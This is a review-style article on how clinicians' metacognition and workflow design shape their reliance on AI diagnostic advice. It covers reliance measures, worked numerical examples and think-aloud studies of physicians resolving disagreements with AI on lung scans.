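# Clinician Metacognition and Workflow Integration in the Use of AI Advice

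## Metacognition, reliance and workflow in clinical decisions

AI systems now advise clinicians on individual patients. The advice may be a mark on a scan, a probability of disease, or a written answer from a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text, such as the models behind ChatGPT. In most settings the clinician still makes the decision, so a more accurate system does not automatically produce better care. Much depends on the clinician's metacognition, the monitoring and control of their own thinking, such as noticing doubt and deciding to look again. Much also depends on workflow integration, which is how the advice fits into clinical work: when it appears, what triggers it, what response it requires and how much time it takes.

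Suppose a dermatologist examines a mole and judges it harmless, but the software classes it as malignant. To settle the disagreement, she needs to estimate how likely she is to be right about this mole (self-monitoring) and how likely the software is to be right about it (system-monitoring). Her years of practice and the software's score in published tests are not enough. In *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, a conceptual paper without new data, Hanhart and Zohar (2026) argue that clinical experience prepares physicians for self-monitoring, but that they cannot use it to answer the system-monitoring question, "is this output reliable for this patient?" To answer that, a clinician has to know which patients the system learned from, where it tends to fail, and whether the present patient resembles the ones in its tests.

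Hanhart and Zohar give the example of a resident who receives a negative result from IDx-DR, software that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. In its main trial, the system caught 87.2% of diseased patients and correctly cleared 90.7% of healthy ones. But the investigators had deliberately enrolled extra patients likely to have the disease, and the resident's image is near the bottom of the quality range on which they tested the system. Hanhart and Zohar conclude that the resident cannot tell from the published record whether to rely on this result. That seems slightly too strong, because if the patient resembles the trial population, the trial's error rate is a reasonable first guess at the chance of an error here. However, an average error rate cannot identify the particular patients on whom the system fails, which is what a clinician deciding whether to overrule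 it is trying to do.

### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

Psychologists divide metacognition into monitoring and control. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) applies this division to medicine. A physician who asks herself whether she remembers treating a similar patient is monitoring. If she then looks something up or refers the patient to a specialist, she is exercising control. Monitoring does not always lead to control, since a physician may feel doubt and do nothing about it.

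Monitoring can be accurate in two quite different ways. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. A physician who expects 10% of her initial diagnoses to be wrong, and turns out to be wrong on 10%, has good calibration. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. (Fraundorf and colleagues call it resolution, and forecasters often call it discrimination.)

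Two hypothetical physicians show the difference between calibration and sensitivity. Each diagnoses 100 patients and gets 70 right. Dr. A reports 70% confidence for every patient. She is perfectly calibrated, but she has no sensitivity because her confidence is the same whether she is right or wrong. Dr. B reports 95% confidence for the 70 patients she gets right and 85% for the 30 she gets wrong. Her average confidence is 92%, so she is overconfident by 22 percentage points. But her sensitivity is perfect because she is always less confident when she is wrong, and a colleague who knew this pattern could recheck every diagnosis she gives 85%.

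Dr. B's confidence is the more useful of the two for settling a disagreement, despite the overconfidence. The same reasoning applies to the AI's confidence score. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) models a person who follows an AI's answer only when the AI's score indicates that it is more likely to be right than the person is. The score's sensitivity is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. Suppose the person is right 75% of the time and always equally confident. With an AI that is right 85% of the time but has a sensitivity of only 0.64, the paper's formula predicts that the pair will be right about 85% of the time. With an AI that is right only 75% of the time but has a sensitivity of 0.92, the prediction rises to about 88%. The pair does better with the less accurate AI because the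 person can tell more reliably from its scores when to ignore it.

This result holds only if the person has something to contribute. If they are guessing, they should always follow the AI, and only its accuracy matters. The model also assumes that people know their own chances of being right and choose optimally. Li and Steyvers tested the idea with 110 online participants, who picked the most frequent colour among moving dots. Higher AI sensitivity improved their decisions, though this task is very different from clinical decisions. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor sensitivity, because engineers can often rescale a trained system's scores, whereas improving sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training.

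### How accurately physicians assess themselves

Physicians' self-assessments predict their performance only weakly to moderately, according to the medical reviews that Fraundorf and colleagues summarise. They predict clinical performance less well than factual knowledge, and physicians who misjudge themselves tend to be overconfident. One likely reason is poor feedback, since a patient with a wrong diagnosis may recover anyway, go to another hospital or die, and the physician may never learn of the error.

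Researchers disagree about how much physicians' overconfidence matters. Some regard it as the central problem. Others reply that physicians rarely need to grade their overall performance, and that knowing which cases to slow down on protects patients. Fraundorf and colleagues think both abilities are valuable, and note that many studies never separated them. For AI advice, the ability to judge individual cases matters more, because each disagreement between a physician and the AI concerns one patient.

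Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, did separate them. They showed 50 skin photographs to 67 medical students, residents and board-certified dermatologists (the paper's counts vary slightly). For each photograph, participants chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 33% to 100%, and picked a next step: do nothing, order tests, consult someone or treat. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 6.3 points among the dermatologists, 5.5 among the residents and 14.8 among the students.

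Sensitivity followed experience more closely. It was measured with a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that confidence is unrelated to correctness. Dermatologists scored 0.35 and residents 0.23, while the students' 0.07 did not differ reliably from zero. A similar correlation between confidence and the choice to act or do nothing was 0.53, 0.24 and 0.09, respectively. Even the certified dermatologists had only a modest sense of which answers were wrong, but they did let it guide what they did next. On the ten melanomas, 12% of responses combined a wrong diagnosis with the recommendation to do nothing. This was a small pilot, and photographs without a patient history are harder to judge than patients in a clinic, so the exact gaps may not hold in practice.

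There is less evidence on system-monitoring. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports a quasi-experiment with 20 physicians at a Japanese medical university, ten of whom had to judge how far to trust the AI. These ten judged correctly in 123 of 200 cases (61.5%). They diagnosed 54.5% of those cases correctly, against 20.8% of the cases in which they misjudged the AI. This difference does not show that judging the AI well improves diagnosis, because easy cases would make both the diagnosis and the judgment about the AI easier. The ten physicians also diagnosed no better overall than the ten who did not do the exercise (41.5% correct against 46%, not a significant difference).

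Telling clinicians to reflect harder is probably not the remedy. Hanhart and Zohar cite a decade of evidence that general instruction about biases and reflective habits does not consistently improve diagnostic accuracy. They name one exception, a structured exercise in which the physician lists the case features for and against the leading diagnosis. They think it works because it makes the physician retrieve knowledge about the case in hand.

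### Right and wrong clinicians, right and wrong advice

The initial assessment is the diagnosis or plan that a clinician holds before considering the AI's advice. The assessment and the advice can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis (Rosenbacke, 2025), names three errors that can follow. The case counts in the table are invented.

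| Initial assessment | AI advice | Cases in 100 | What the clinician should do | Error otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | Keep the answer | Dropping a right answer that both shared |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keep the answer | Over-reliance ("false conflict") |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switch to the AI's answer | Under-reliance ("true conflict") |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Look for another answer | Shared error ("false confirmation") |

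Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, pushes clinicians towards over-reliance. Researchers often look for it by comparing clinicians' accuracy when the advice is right with their accuracy when it is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it did not, and their confidence did not track the software's accuracy. This gap suggests automation bias, but it can't show how many clinicians the wrong advice turned away from a right answer, because some would have been wrong anyway. Researchers can separate the two groups only if they record each clinician's assessment before showing the advice.

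Shared errors, the last row of the table, are easy to neglect because nothing alerts anyone to them. Rosenbacke had eleven physicians diagnose recurrent ear infections in children, first alone and then with AI, for a total of 330 diagnoses. Shared errors made up over two-thirds of the mistakes. A study of eleven physicians and one task cannot establish that share for medicine in general, but the finding is evidence against a policy of letting physicians stop thinking once the AI agrees.

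### Measuring reliance with RAIR and RSR

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced two fractions for the middle rows of the table. Participants answer, see the AI's advice, and answer again.

Of the cases in which the clinician was first wrong and the AI was right, relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the proportion in which the clinician switched to the right answer.

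Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the proportion of cases in which the clinician kept the right answer, among those where the clinician was initially right and the AI was wrong.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the AI confirms the person's first answer, reasoning that if the answer is the same at all three steps, nobody can tell whom the person relied on. If the first answer and the AI's advice are both wrong but the person's final answer is right, they regard that as collaboration rather than reliance.

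Not all studies count reliance this way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that used an older scheme, ten that used the one from Schemmer and colleagues and two that used a third. The older scheme ignores the person's initial assessment, so it records over-reliance whenever the final answer matches wrong advice, even if the person had given that answer before seeing the advice (*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, 2024). Reported "over-reliance" may therefore include cases where the person and the AI made the same error independently.

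Schemmer and colleagues also use the term "appropriate reliance" only when the person with the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Whether this happens depends on the mix of cases as well as on the two fractions, as the invented 100 cases show.

### A worked example with 100 cases

Without advice the clinician gets 65 + 10 = 75 cases right. The AI alone gets 65 + 20 = 85. Assume that answers on which both agree do not change, and that in the five cases where neither is right the final answer stays wrong. Then the clinician's final score is

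65 + 10 × RSR + 20 × RAIR.

A clinician using AI advice does better than she would alone if the last two terms add up to more than 10, which means RAIR must exceed (1 − RSR) ÷ 2. To do better than the AI alone, she needs them to add up to more than 20, so RAIR must exceed 1 − (RSR ÷ 2). If she keeps 80% of her right answers when the AI's advice is wrong (RSR = 0.8), she must accept more than 10% of the AI's corrections to improve on her own score and more than 60% to outperform the AI.

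| How the clinician handles disagreements | RSR | RAIR | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 1 | 0 | 75 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80 |
| Defends her own answers well, accepts half the corrections | 0.9 | 0.5 | 84 |
| Always follows the AI | 0 | 1 | 85 |
| Judges fairly well in both directions | 0.8 | 0.7 | 87 |
| Judges perfectly | 1 | 1 | 95 |

The ceiling is 95 because neither the clinician nor the AI has the right answer in the remaining five cases. It holds only under the assumptions. When a task allows many diagnoses, the clinician and the AI can both be wrong in different ways, and their disagreement might lead the clinician to reassess the patient and find a third, correct answer. A clinician might also abandon a right answer that the AI shares, which would lower the score below the formula's result.

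The coin toss scores 80, five points above the clinician alone, without using any judgment. A clinician who switches to the AI's answer in a fixed share of disagreements, regardless of who is right, has an RAIR equal to that share and an RSR equal to the remainder. The two then add up to 1, and the score can't exceed 85. An RSR of 0.7 is therefore not evidence of good judgment unless the RAIR is also considered.

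In the original experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online participants to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Among those who saw the AI's verdict without any explanation, RSR was 72% and RAIR was 30%. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but these participants were mostly just reluctant to switch. An RSR of 72% means they gave up a right answer in 28% of cases, nearly as often as they gave up a wrong one (30%). In a second group, the software highlighted the words behind its verdict. Those participants gave up a right answer in 31% of cases and a wrong one in 39%, which does look like some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

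Clinicians can be even more reluctant to rely on AI advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues measured an RAIR of about 10% and an RSR of about 86% in dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025). These values would give 75.6 in the invented example.

### Timing, trigger, required response and time cost

RAIR and RSR depend on the workflow as well as the clinician, although the formula treats them as if they belonged to the clinician alone. The most obvious workflow factor is timing. When the AI gives the first opinion, the clinician sees it before recording an initial assessment and may anchor on it, which means that the information seen first influences later judgment. The clinician may then have no independent answer to weigh the advice against. When the AI gives the second opinion, any disagreement is visible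 and gives the clinician a reason to check. However, people can cling to what they have already written down, as Rosenbacke saw physicians do with wrong initial diagnoses. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a framework from September 2026, proposes that the software ask for the clinician's provisional alternatives, and for the findings that would decide between them, before it shows its own answer.

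The timing of advice also limits what the research can show. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer before they saw advice, and 20 relied on novices. Hanhart and Zohar describe a clinic in which the algorithm's conclusion is available before the physician begins. RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated directly there, because nobody records an initial assessment.

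Which cases receive advice depends on what triggers it. Physicians usually consult a colleague when they feel doubt. Software that gives advice only on request also depends on clinicians' self-monitoring, which tends to be weak. The participants who mistook a melanoma for something harmless and chose to do nothing would probably not have asked. Advice on every case reaches errors that clinicians don't suspect, but it also arrives in the many cases where the clinician was right, and people may learn to dismiss it. A system that interrupts only when it disagrees with the clinician requires less attention, but it gives no warning when both make the same error.

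A system may require no response, a click, or a written reason for accepting or rejecting the advice. Requiring a reason can make a clinician look at the evidence again, but in a busy service the clinician may just type a habitual phrase. Whatever response is required, the clinician needs something to check the advice against. Hanhart and Zohar recount an observational study of three hospital radiology departments in which only one department's radiologists seriously examined the AI's outputs. In the other two, clinicians accepted or dismissed the outputs without engaging with them. The radiologists who did examine the outputs read chest CT scans and could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier images, whereas a single hand X-ray offered almost none of these checks.

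Checking also takes time. In the 100 invented cases, the clinician and the AI disagree on 30, and re-examining those at two minutes each takes an hour. The five shared errors are among the 70 cases on which they agree, so a clinician who hopes to catch those as well must re-examine all 100, which takes three hours and twenty minutes. Hanhart and Zohar warn that a busy service cuts this time first, and that training clinicians to question an output achieves little if the service then leaves them no time to do it.

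## How physicians reasoned when AI contradicted them on lung scans

RAIR and RSR measure how often clinicians decide correctly after disagreeing with AI, but not how they reached those decisions. Two physicians may reject the same wrong advice, one because she rechecked the scan and found nothing to support it, the other because she ignores software. Only the first is likely to notice when the software is right. To study such differences, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues had physicians think aloud while they used an AI system to diagnose patients (*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, 2021).

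Participants had to diagnose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease usually detected with breathing tests. The researchers had built a system that estimates lung measurements from a computed tomography (CT) scan. Its screen showed the scan, a table of the measurements, and one line recommending "COPD" or "NO COPD". The scans came from real patients and the system had calculated the measurements, but the recommendation was a mock-up that the researchers set to be right or wrong. No participant questioned whether it came from an AI.

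The main experiment had 47 novices, of whom 26 were medical students and 21 were physicians with six to twelve months of clinical work. Each diagnosed three patients, the first from the scan alone and the other two with the full screen. The AI's recommendation was right for one of those two and wrong for the other, in random order. An introductory video had told participants that the AI's advice was 90% accurate. A radiologist and a lung specialist had chosen the patients, two with COPD and one healthy, because the diagnoses were unambiguous. Participants could therefore catch a wrong recommendation by checking it against the scan and the table beside it.

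The researchers then ran the task with a group of 21 other novices, who saw the recommendation only after the scan and the table, and a group of 12 radiologists, who had about nine years of experience on average.

### Accuracy with right and wrong advice

| Group | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All novices in the main experiment (47) | 76.6% | 90.5% | 54.5% |
| Students (26) | 80.8% | 87.0% | 45.8% |
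| Physicians in their first clinical year (21) | 71.4% | 94.7% | 65.0% |
| Experienced radiologists (12) | 83.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% |

The novices' figures exclude five trials with right advice and three with wrong advice because those participants reported not seeing the recommendation. Wrong advice lowered the novices' accuracy by 22 percentage points, which was statistically significant. The 14-point gain from right advice was only marginally significant.

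Jussupow and colleagues also used the recordings to work out each novice's initial diagnosis. Of the 44 novices who received wrong advice, 36 started with the right diagnosis and 24 finished with it. The other eight started with the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. Assuming those eight did not change their minds, 24 of the 36 kept the right diagnosis and 12 gave it up, which is an RSR of 67%. Of the 42 who received right advice, eight started with a wrong diagnosis and four finished with one. Assuming again that novices who agreed with the AI did not change their minds, four of the eight switched to the right diagnosis, which is a RAIR of 50%.

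Those two fractions add up to 1.17, a little above the 1 a clinician would get by switching at random, so the novices had some ability to tell right advice from wrong. But the RAIR was calculated from only eight people. Over-reliance may also be worse than the RSR of 67% suggests, because the recommendation was on the screen from the beginning and some of the eight novices who "started" with the AI's wrong diagnosis had taken it from the AI.

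Physicians can lose a third of their correct diagnoses to wrong advice even when they are experienced or using older software. Jussupow and colleagues cite an older mammogram study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule incorrect computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

### Belief conflict and validation conflict

Jussupow and colleagues explain these results by drawing on naturalistic decision making, a branch of psychology that studies how people make complex decisions in real settings. On this account, people quickly form a mental model of a situation from the first cues, often by recognising a familiar pattern. The researchers call this model a frame, and in their experiment it corresponds to the initial assessment. People tend to keep their frame until something contradicts it.

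If the AI's advice agrees with the physician's initial assessment, the physician usually keeps that assessment and does little further checking. If the advice disagrees, the physician has to resolve the conflict, a process the model divides into two stages.

In the first stage, the belief conflict, the physician weighs her trust in herself against her trust in the system. Her self-monitoring is what psychologists call a feeling of rightness, a conviction that she can get this sort of case right. Her system-monitoring is an equally general belief about how capable the software is. Neither requires another look at the patient's data. If one belief is much stronger than the other, she decides on that basis and stops.

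If neither is dominant, she enters the validation conflict and goes back to the data. Self-monitoring now means retracing her own steps, for example by asking whether the dark areas on the scan really support her diagnosis. In system-monitoring, she tries to work out how the AI reached its answer and whether the data support it. As she checks, her confidence in her own diagnosis and her estimate of the AI's accuracy both change. She may repeat these checks several times before settling on whichever answer seems better supported.

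The researchers observed three kinds of metacognitive control. Physicians re-examined the data, deliberately included or excluded certain information (one tried to avoid distraction by not looking at the AI's recommendation), or said they wanted help from a human expert, which the experiment did not allow.

Physicians can settle a disagreement better in the validation conflict than in the belief conflict because the validation conflict involves evidence about the patient. But they can go back to the data and still examine only one side of the disagreement. In the protocols, this was a common reason physicians got a case wrong after seemingly careful work.

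### The five patterns

Jussupow and colleagues sorted the protocols into five patterns, three of which have two variants.

In the confirmation pattern, the physician and the AI agree. In its data-based variant, the physician forms an assessment from the evidence, and the AI's advice supports it. Participant 11 remarked on dark lung tissue, a low mean density and a high proportion of abnormally dark volume, concluded that the patient had COPD, and noted that the AI agreed. The physicians did almost no monitoring afterward because nothing seemed wrong. They were the most confident group, with a mean rating of 3.47 on the study's questionnaire.

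In the AI-based variant, the physician builds the assessment on the advice. Participant 31 assessed a healthy patient for whom the system had wrongly recommended "COPD". The participant read the recommendation first, then saw that the base of the lungs looked fairly normal and that there was much less dark tissue than in the previous patient, but still diagnosed a milder case of COPD. This physician had remarked that it would be "stupid not to believe" the system. The physician never held a separate opinion that could conflict with the advice, and Jussupow and colleagues describe physicians in this position as fully confident.

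The two variants are harder to tell apart than they seem. Like Participant 31, Participant 11, the example of data-based confirmation, began by reading out the AI's diagnosis. He then named more evidence for it than Participant 31 did, but the recording doesn't show whether he would have read that evidence the same way without the advice. In an interview study, *Nothing works without the doctor*, some physicians took the system's recommendation as their starting point, while a large proportion preferred to complete their own assessment first and then compare.

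In the second pattern, belief conformity, physicians settled a disagreement with the AI according to whether they believed more in their own judgment or in the system. Some ignored the AI. Participant 12 noticed its "NO COPD" recommendation but said he would still diagnose COPD, and gave no reason. His strong feeling of rightness outweighed his weak belief in the system. Few novices ignored the AI when its advice appeared together with the other information.

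More of the physicians favoured the AI. Participant 20 had correctly concluded that her patient had COPD when she noticed the recommendation "NO COPD". She tried to judge the tool's accuracy and her own, reflected that she was not an expert on the disease, and said that in a clinic she would consult someone who was. Since she had to answer, she chose "NO COPD". Afterwards she recalled wondering "who's right now, me or the tool?" Physicians who favoured the AI gave lower confidence ratings on average (1.81) than those who followed any other reasoning pattern, and half of them said they would have liked to consult a human expert.

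Participant 20's decision was more reasonable than it sounds, given what the researchers had told her. If a novice is right 77% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, then the AI alone is right in 0.90 × 0.23 = 21% of cases and the novice alone in 0.10 × 0.77 = 8%. With only two possible answers, one of them must be right whenever they disagree, so the AI would be right in about 73% of disagreements. In the experiment it was right in only 8 of 44 disagreements (18%), because the researchers had made half its advice wrong. Participant 20 was reasoning from false information, but she can still be faulted for relying on the odds when the evidence that would have settled the matter was on her screen.

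Physicians in the third pattern, self-justification, returned to the evidence, but only to the parts that had led them to their first answer. They actively engaged in self-monitoring but did almost no system-monitoring. In a typical self-monitoring remark, Participant 43 could not understand why one measurement should be 0%. A physician who asks only such questions may confirm a right diagnosis or repeat a wrong one. Many self-justifiers in this experiment were right, yet their mean confidence was only 2.13.

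In the fourth pattern, system-justification, physicians instead examined the AI's answer and neglected their own reasoning. Some looked for evidence to support the AI's answer. In another of his trials, Participant 11 had listed several signs of COPD before he saw the recommendation "NO COPD". He noticed that one measurement was still higher than in a healthy person, and decided that the patient might just have emphysema, a form of lung damage that often accompanies COPD but can occur without it. This let him agree with the AI while still acknowledging that the lungs were diseased. His compromise was wrong, and a real patient might have gone without treatment for COPD. Mean confidence among physicians who supported the AI in this way was 2.80.

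Other physicians explained away the AI's answer. Participant 17 picked out one density value that seemed inconsistent with the rest and decided that it had caused the system's error. Participant 22 supposed that the software had missed the emphysema because an image was rendered incorrectly. Both explanations were false, since all the measurements supported the correct diagnosis and the images had no such faults. The explanations happened to protect both physicians from wrong advice, but a physician could dismiss correct advice with an equally plausible one. The recommendation came without reasons, so physicians could only guess how the system had reached it. Providing reasons might help, though their form matters. Mean confidence was high, at 3.34.

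In the fifth pattern, active consideration, physicians checked both their own diagnosis and the AI's. Participant 18 went through the table, concluded that her patient had COPD, and then saw the recommendation "NO COPD", which she said she had deliberately not looked at while making her diagnosis. She compared the scan with the previous patient's and conceded that the air pockets were less striking this time, which counted in the AI's favour. She then went over the image again from top to bottom, found that it still did not look like a normal lung, and kept her diagnosis. Mean confidence in this pattern was 3.30.

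Confidence was a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning. Physicians who explained the AI away with invented reasons were about as confident as those who had weighed both sides, while many self-justifiers doubted correct diagnoses. Rechecking only the low-confidence cases would have missed Participant 31's mistake if that physician was as confident as others who based their diagnosis on the advice. However, the confidence averages come from very few decisions. The novices in the main experiment disagreed with the AI 44 times, an average of about seven for each of the six ways of handling a disagreement.

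### Why only active consideration works in both directions

The table shows what each response leads to if a physician follows it strictly.

| Response to disagreement | Checks own reasoning | Checks the AI's answer | AI right, physician wrong | AI wrong, physician right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the AI | No | No | Stays wrong | Stays right |
| Favouring the AI | No | No | Becomes right | Becomes wrong |
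| Self-justification | Yes | No | Stays wrong | Stays right |
| Supporting the AI | No | Only for support | Becomes right | Becomes wrong |
| Explaining the AI away | No | Only for faults | Stays wrong | Stays right |
| Active consideration | Yes | Yes | Usually becomes right | Usually stays right |

In each of the first five responses, the physician settles the disagreement in advance. A physician who always uses one of them, or mixes them without regard to who is right, tells right advice from wrong no better than chance. Only active consideration requires the physician to examine the evidence for both answers before deciding.

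Real physicians reason less rigidly than the table implies. A physician who looks for evidence to support wrong advice may find none and change their mind. But effort alone doesn't protect against errors. Self-justification and both kinds of system-justification take effort, and a physician who puts more effort into one side of the comparison is just as vulnerable to errors on the other.

### Novices and experienced radiologists

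Nine years of experience changed how physicians made mistakes, but there is little sign that it led them to make fewer. None of the radiologists based their assessment on the AI's advice. They recognised patterns in the scans, considered more alternative diagnoses than the novices, and re-examined more when incorrect advice contradicted them. They were also more likely to ignore correct advice. They scored 83.3% both with correct advice and with no advice. With incorrect advice they scored 66.7%, which was not significantly better than the novices' 54.5%.

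That last result surprised Jussupow and colleagues. They attribute it to radiologists who supported the AI by looking for a diagnosis that fitted both their own findings and its recommendation, much as Participant 11 did with emphysema. Perhaps the radiologists' knowledge worked against them, because knowing more diagnoses made it easier to find a compromise.

The comparison between the groups is seriously flawed because eight of the twelve radiologists saw the advice last, whereas all 47 novices in the main experiment saw it from the start. Physicians at every level ignored the AI more often when its advice came last, so the order may explain part of the radiologists' apparent stubbornness. The sample of radiologists is also so small that a score of 83.3% with right advice means two of the twelve got the case wrong.

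Other research partly supports the contrast. In *Do as AI say*, physicians of every level of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether it was attributed to an AI or a human. Those with less expertise in the task were especially inclined to agree with it. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), found that non-experts were more likely than experts to switch from a wrong to a right answer after a correct suggestion. Examiners rejected correct suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. So novices may have both more to gain and more to lose from AI, and the balance depends on how often the AI is right.

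Among the novices, physicians in their first clinical year resisted wrong advice better than students did (65.0% against 45.8%), although they had done worse without advice. This gap doesn't show that a few months on the wards help, because it amounts to only a few people, and Jussupow and colleagues found no significant relation between clinical experience and success with wrong advice.

### When the advice came last

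In the main experiment, the researchers showed the recommendation together with everything else to imitate a radiologist who has several sources in view at once. The 21 novices in the second experiment had to state an initial assessment before seeing the recommendation.

Fewer of them built their diagnosis on the AI's advice, many more ignored the advice when it contradicted them, and nobody explained it away. Accuracy did not differ significantly from the main experiment in any of the three trials, but the groups were too small to rule out an effect of the order. With 44 people in one group and about 21 in the other, accuracy with wrong advice would have had to differ by roughly 25 percentage points to reach statistical significance.

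The change in patterns is more informative than the accuracy figures because it suggests that physicians who commit themselves first may then defend their answer. A larger study, *Calibrating Reliance*, reports results consistent with this. In its simulations, over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Advice raised their average accuracy by only two percentage points, and failing to use good advice was more common than accepting bad advice. Because everyone judged first, the simulations cannot show that the order caused these results. Showing that would require a trial that directly compares the two orders.

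### How accurate the AI has to be

Half the advice in the experiment was wrong, which is far worse than any hospital would accept. The novices' overall accuracy with advice was 72.1%, slightly below their accuracy without it. To estimate what a better system would do, Jussupow and colleagues took the novices' accuracy with right and with wrong advice and changed the mix. If the AI is right in a proportion p of cases, the novices' expected accuracy is

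90.5 × p + 54.5 × (1 − p).

For an AI that is right 90% of the time this gives 81.4 + 5.5 = 86.9%, ten points above the 76.6% that novices achieved alone. The break-even, the point at which advice neither helps nor harms, is where the expression equals 76.6:

p = (76.6 − 54.5) ÷ (90.5 − 54.5) = 0.61.

On these figures, an AI would improve the novices' diagnoses if it were right more than about 61% of the time, and harm them if it were right less often. This threshold is below the novices' own accuracy only because they rejected wrong advice more than half the time.

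By the same expression, novices using an AI that is right 90% of the time would be right 86.9% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. They would do better than the AI alone only if it were right less than about 85% of the time. Jussupow and colleagues say their findings do not suggest that replacing radiologists would make diagnoses more accurate. The experiment did not test this, but their extrapolation does not support the claim for novices on this yes-or-no task.

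The experiment also makes over-reliance look like the main danger because so much of its advice was wrong. In 100 cases with a 90% accurate AI, novices would make about nine errors in the 90 cases with correct advice and between four and five in the ten cases with incorrect advice. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), a later experiment with 125 participants and 50 head scans, found that ignoring correct advice harmed diagnostic performance more than following incorrect advice. Under-reliance was also associated with high uncertainty. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that physicians ignore the AI because they are sure of themselves, although difficult scans might cause both the uncertainty and the rejection of advice.

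The extrapolation is fragile, first because the sample is small. The break-even would be 79% if three more of the 47 novices had been right without advice, and 44% if three fewer had. The predicted ten-point gain has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so Jussupow and colleagues go too far in saying that novices would "clearly" do better with a 90% accurate system.

The 76.6% baseline is also doubtful. In the trial without advice, the novices saw only the scan, without the table of measurements, and this trial always came first, before they had any practice. The baseline therefore probably understates what they could have done with the table and no recommendation. In the two later trials, 70 of 86 initial assessments (81%) were right. If 81% is the fairer baseline, the break-even rises to about 75%, but that baseline is also imperfect because some of those assessments already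 reflected the AI's advice.

Another assumption is that people would treat each piece of advice the same way however often the AI was right. This is reasonable enough for a first encounter, since the participants believed that the system was 90% accurate. But each participant saw only two recommendations. Clinicians might stop checking the advice after months with a reliable system, or start ignoring it after a few conspicuous errors. Jussupow and colleagues cite research showing both reactions.

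Finally, the wrong advice concerned easy patients. A real AI may fail on scans that are also hard for people, and physicians would then be less likely to notice the error. If their accuracy with wrong advice were 30% instead of 54.5%, the AI's break-even accuracy would be 77%. The calculation isn't useful for the experienced radiologists. They scored the same with right advice as with none, which would imply that even a perfect AI could not have helped them, but twelve people are too few to support that conclusion.

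### Whether active consideration causes better decisions

The case for active consideration depends on a classification that the researchers made after the fact, based partly on how each decision ended. A physician who examined the AI's answer might be classified as supporting the AI if they accepted it, or as explaining it away if they rejected it. Some physicians may therefore have reasoned in much the same way but received different labels. Spoken thoughts are also incomplete. Participant 12, who seemed to ignore the AI without a reason, may have looked at the scan again without mentioning it.

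The main experiment produced only eight disagreements in which the AI was right and the physician was wrong. That is too few to show that active consideration also works in such cases, which is half of the argument. The cases were also favourable because the scan and the table always agreed on the right diagnosis, so anyone who looked at them even-handedly would probably find it. Patients in a clinic can have several diseases at once and conflicting test results, and a physician who weighs both sides fairly may still be wrong.

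The experiment was harder than practice in one respect, because Participant 20 wanted an expert's opinion but had to guess. The experiment recorded her doubt as a wrong diagnosis. In a hospital she might have phoned a colleague, and her doubt would have been useful. However, active consideration takes longer than deciding based on belief, and Jussupow and colleagues accept that it may not always be the most efficient choice for a physician with a heavy workload.

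They recommend that training make physicians aware of the steps in their own decisions, and that novices learn traditional skills for interpreting the data so that they can check the advice early on. The experiments tested neither suggestion, but the second fits the evidence better. General instruction about biases has a poor record, as Hanhart and Zohar point out, and a student who cannot interpret a lung scan cannot check the advice.

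A better test of the theory would measure metacognition separately from the decisions it is supposed to improve. Jussupow proposes such a test in *Metacognitions in AI-augmented decision-making*, using data from 117 medical students and doctors who each rated their confidence in 150 diagnoses from CT scans. She would measure how well each person's confidence matched their accuracy without AI, then check whether this predicts how well they perform with it. She expects people with better metacognition to rely on the AI more selectively.

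## Dermatologists' confidence and their reluctance to change a diagnosis

Jussupow's proposed test requires data on both the confidence and the reliance of many clinicians. Küper and colleagues collected roughly this kind of data from 223 dermatologists, who had an average of 15.5 years of experience. They recruited participants mainly through one email to the members of the German dermatologists' professional association.

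Each dermatologist judged 24 photographs of skin lesions by placing a slider between 0 (definitely benign) and 100 (definitely malignant). An AI's estimate then appeared next to their own, and they could move the slider again. The researchers simulated the AI, making it right on 19 images and wrong on five picked at random, and told participants it was 80% accurate. An answer counted as right if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one, so anything in between counted as wrong.

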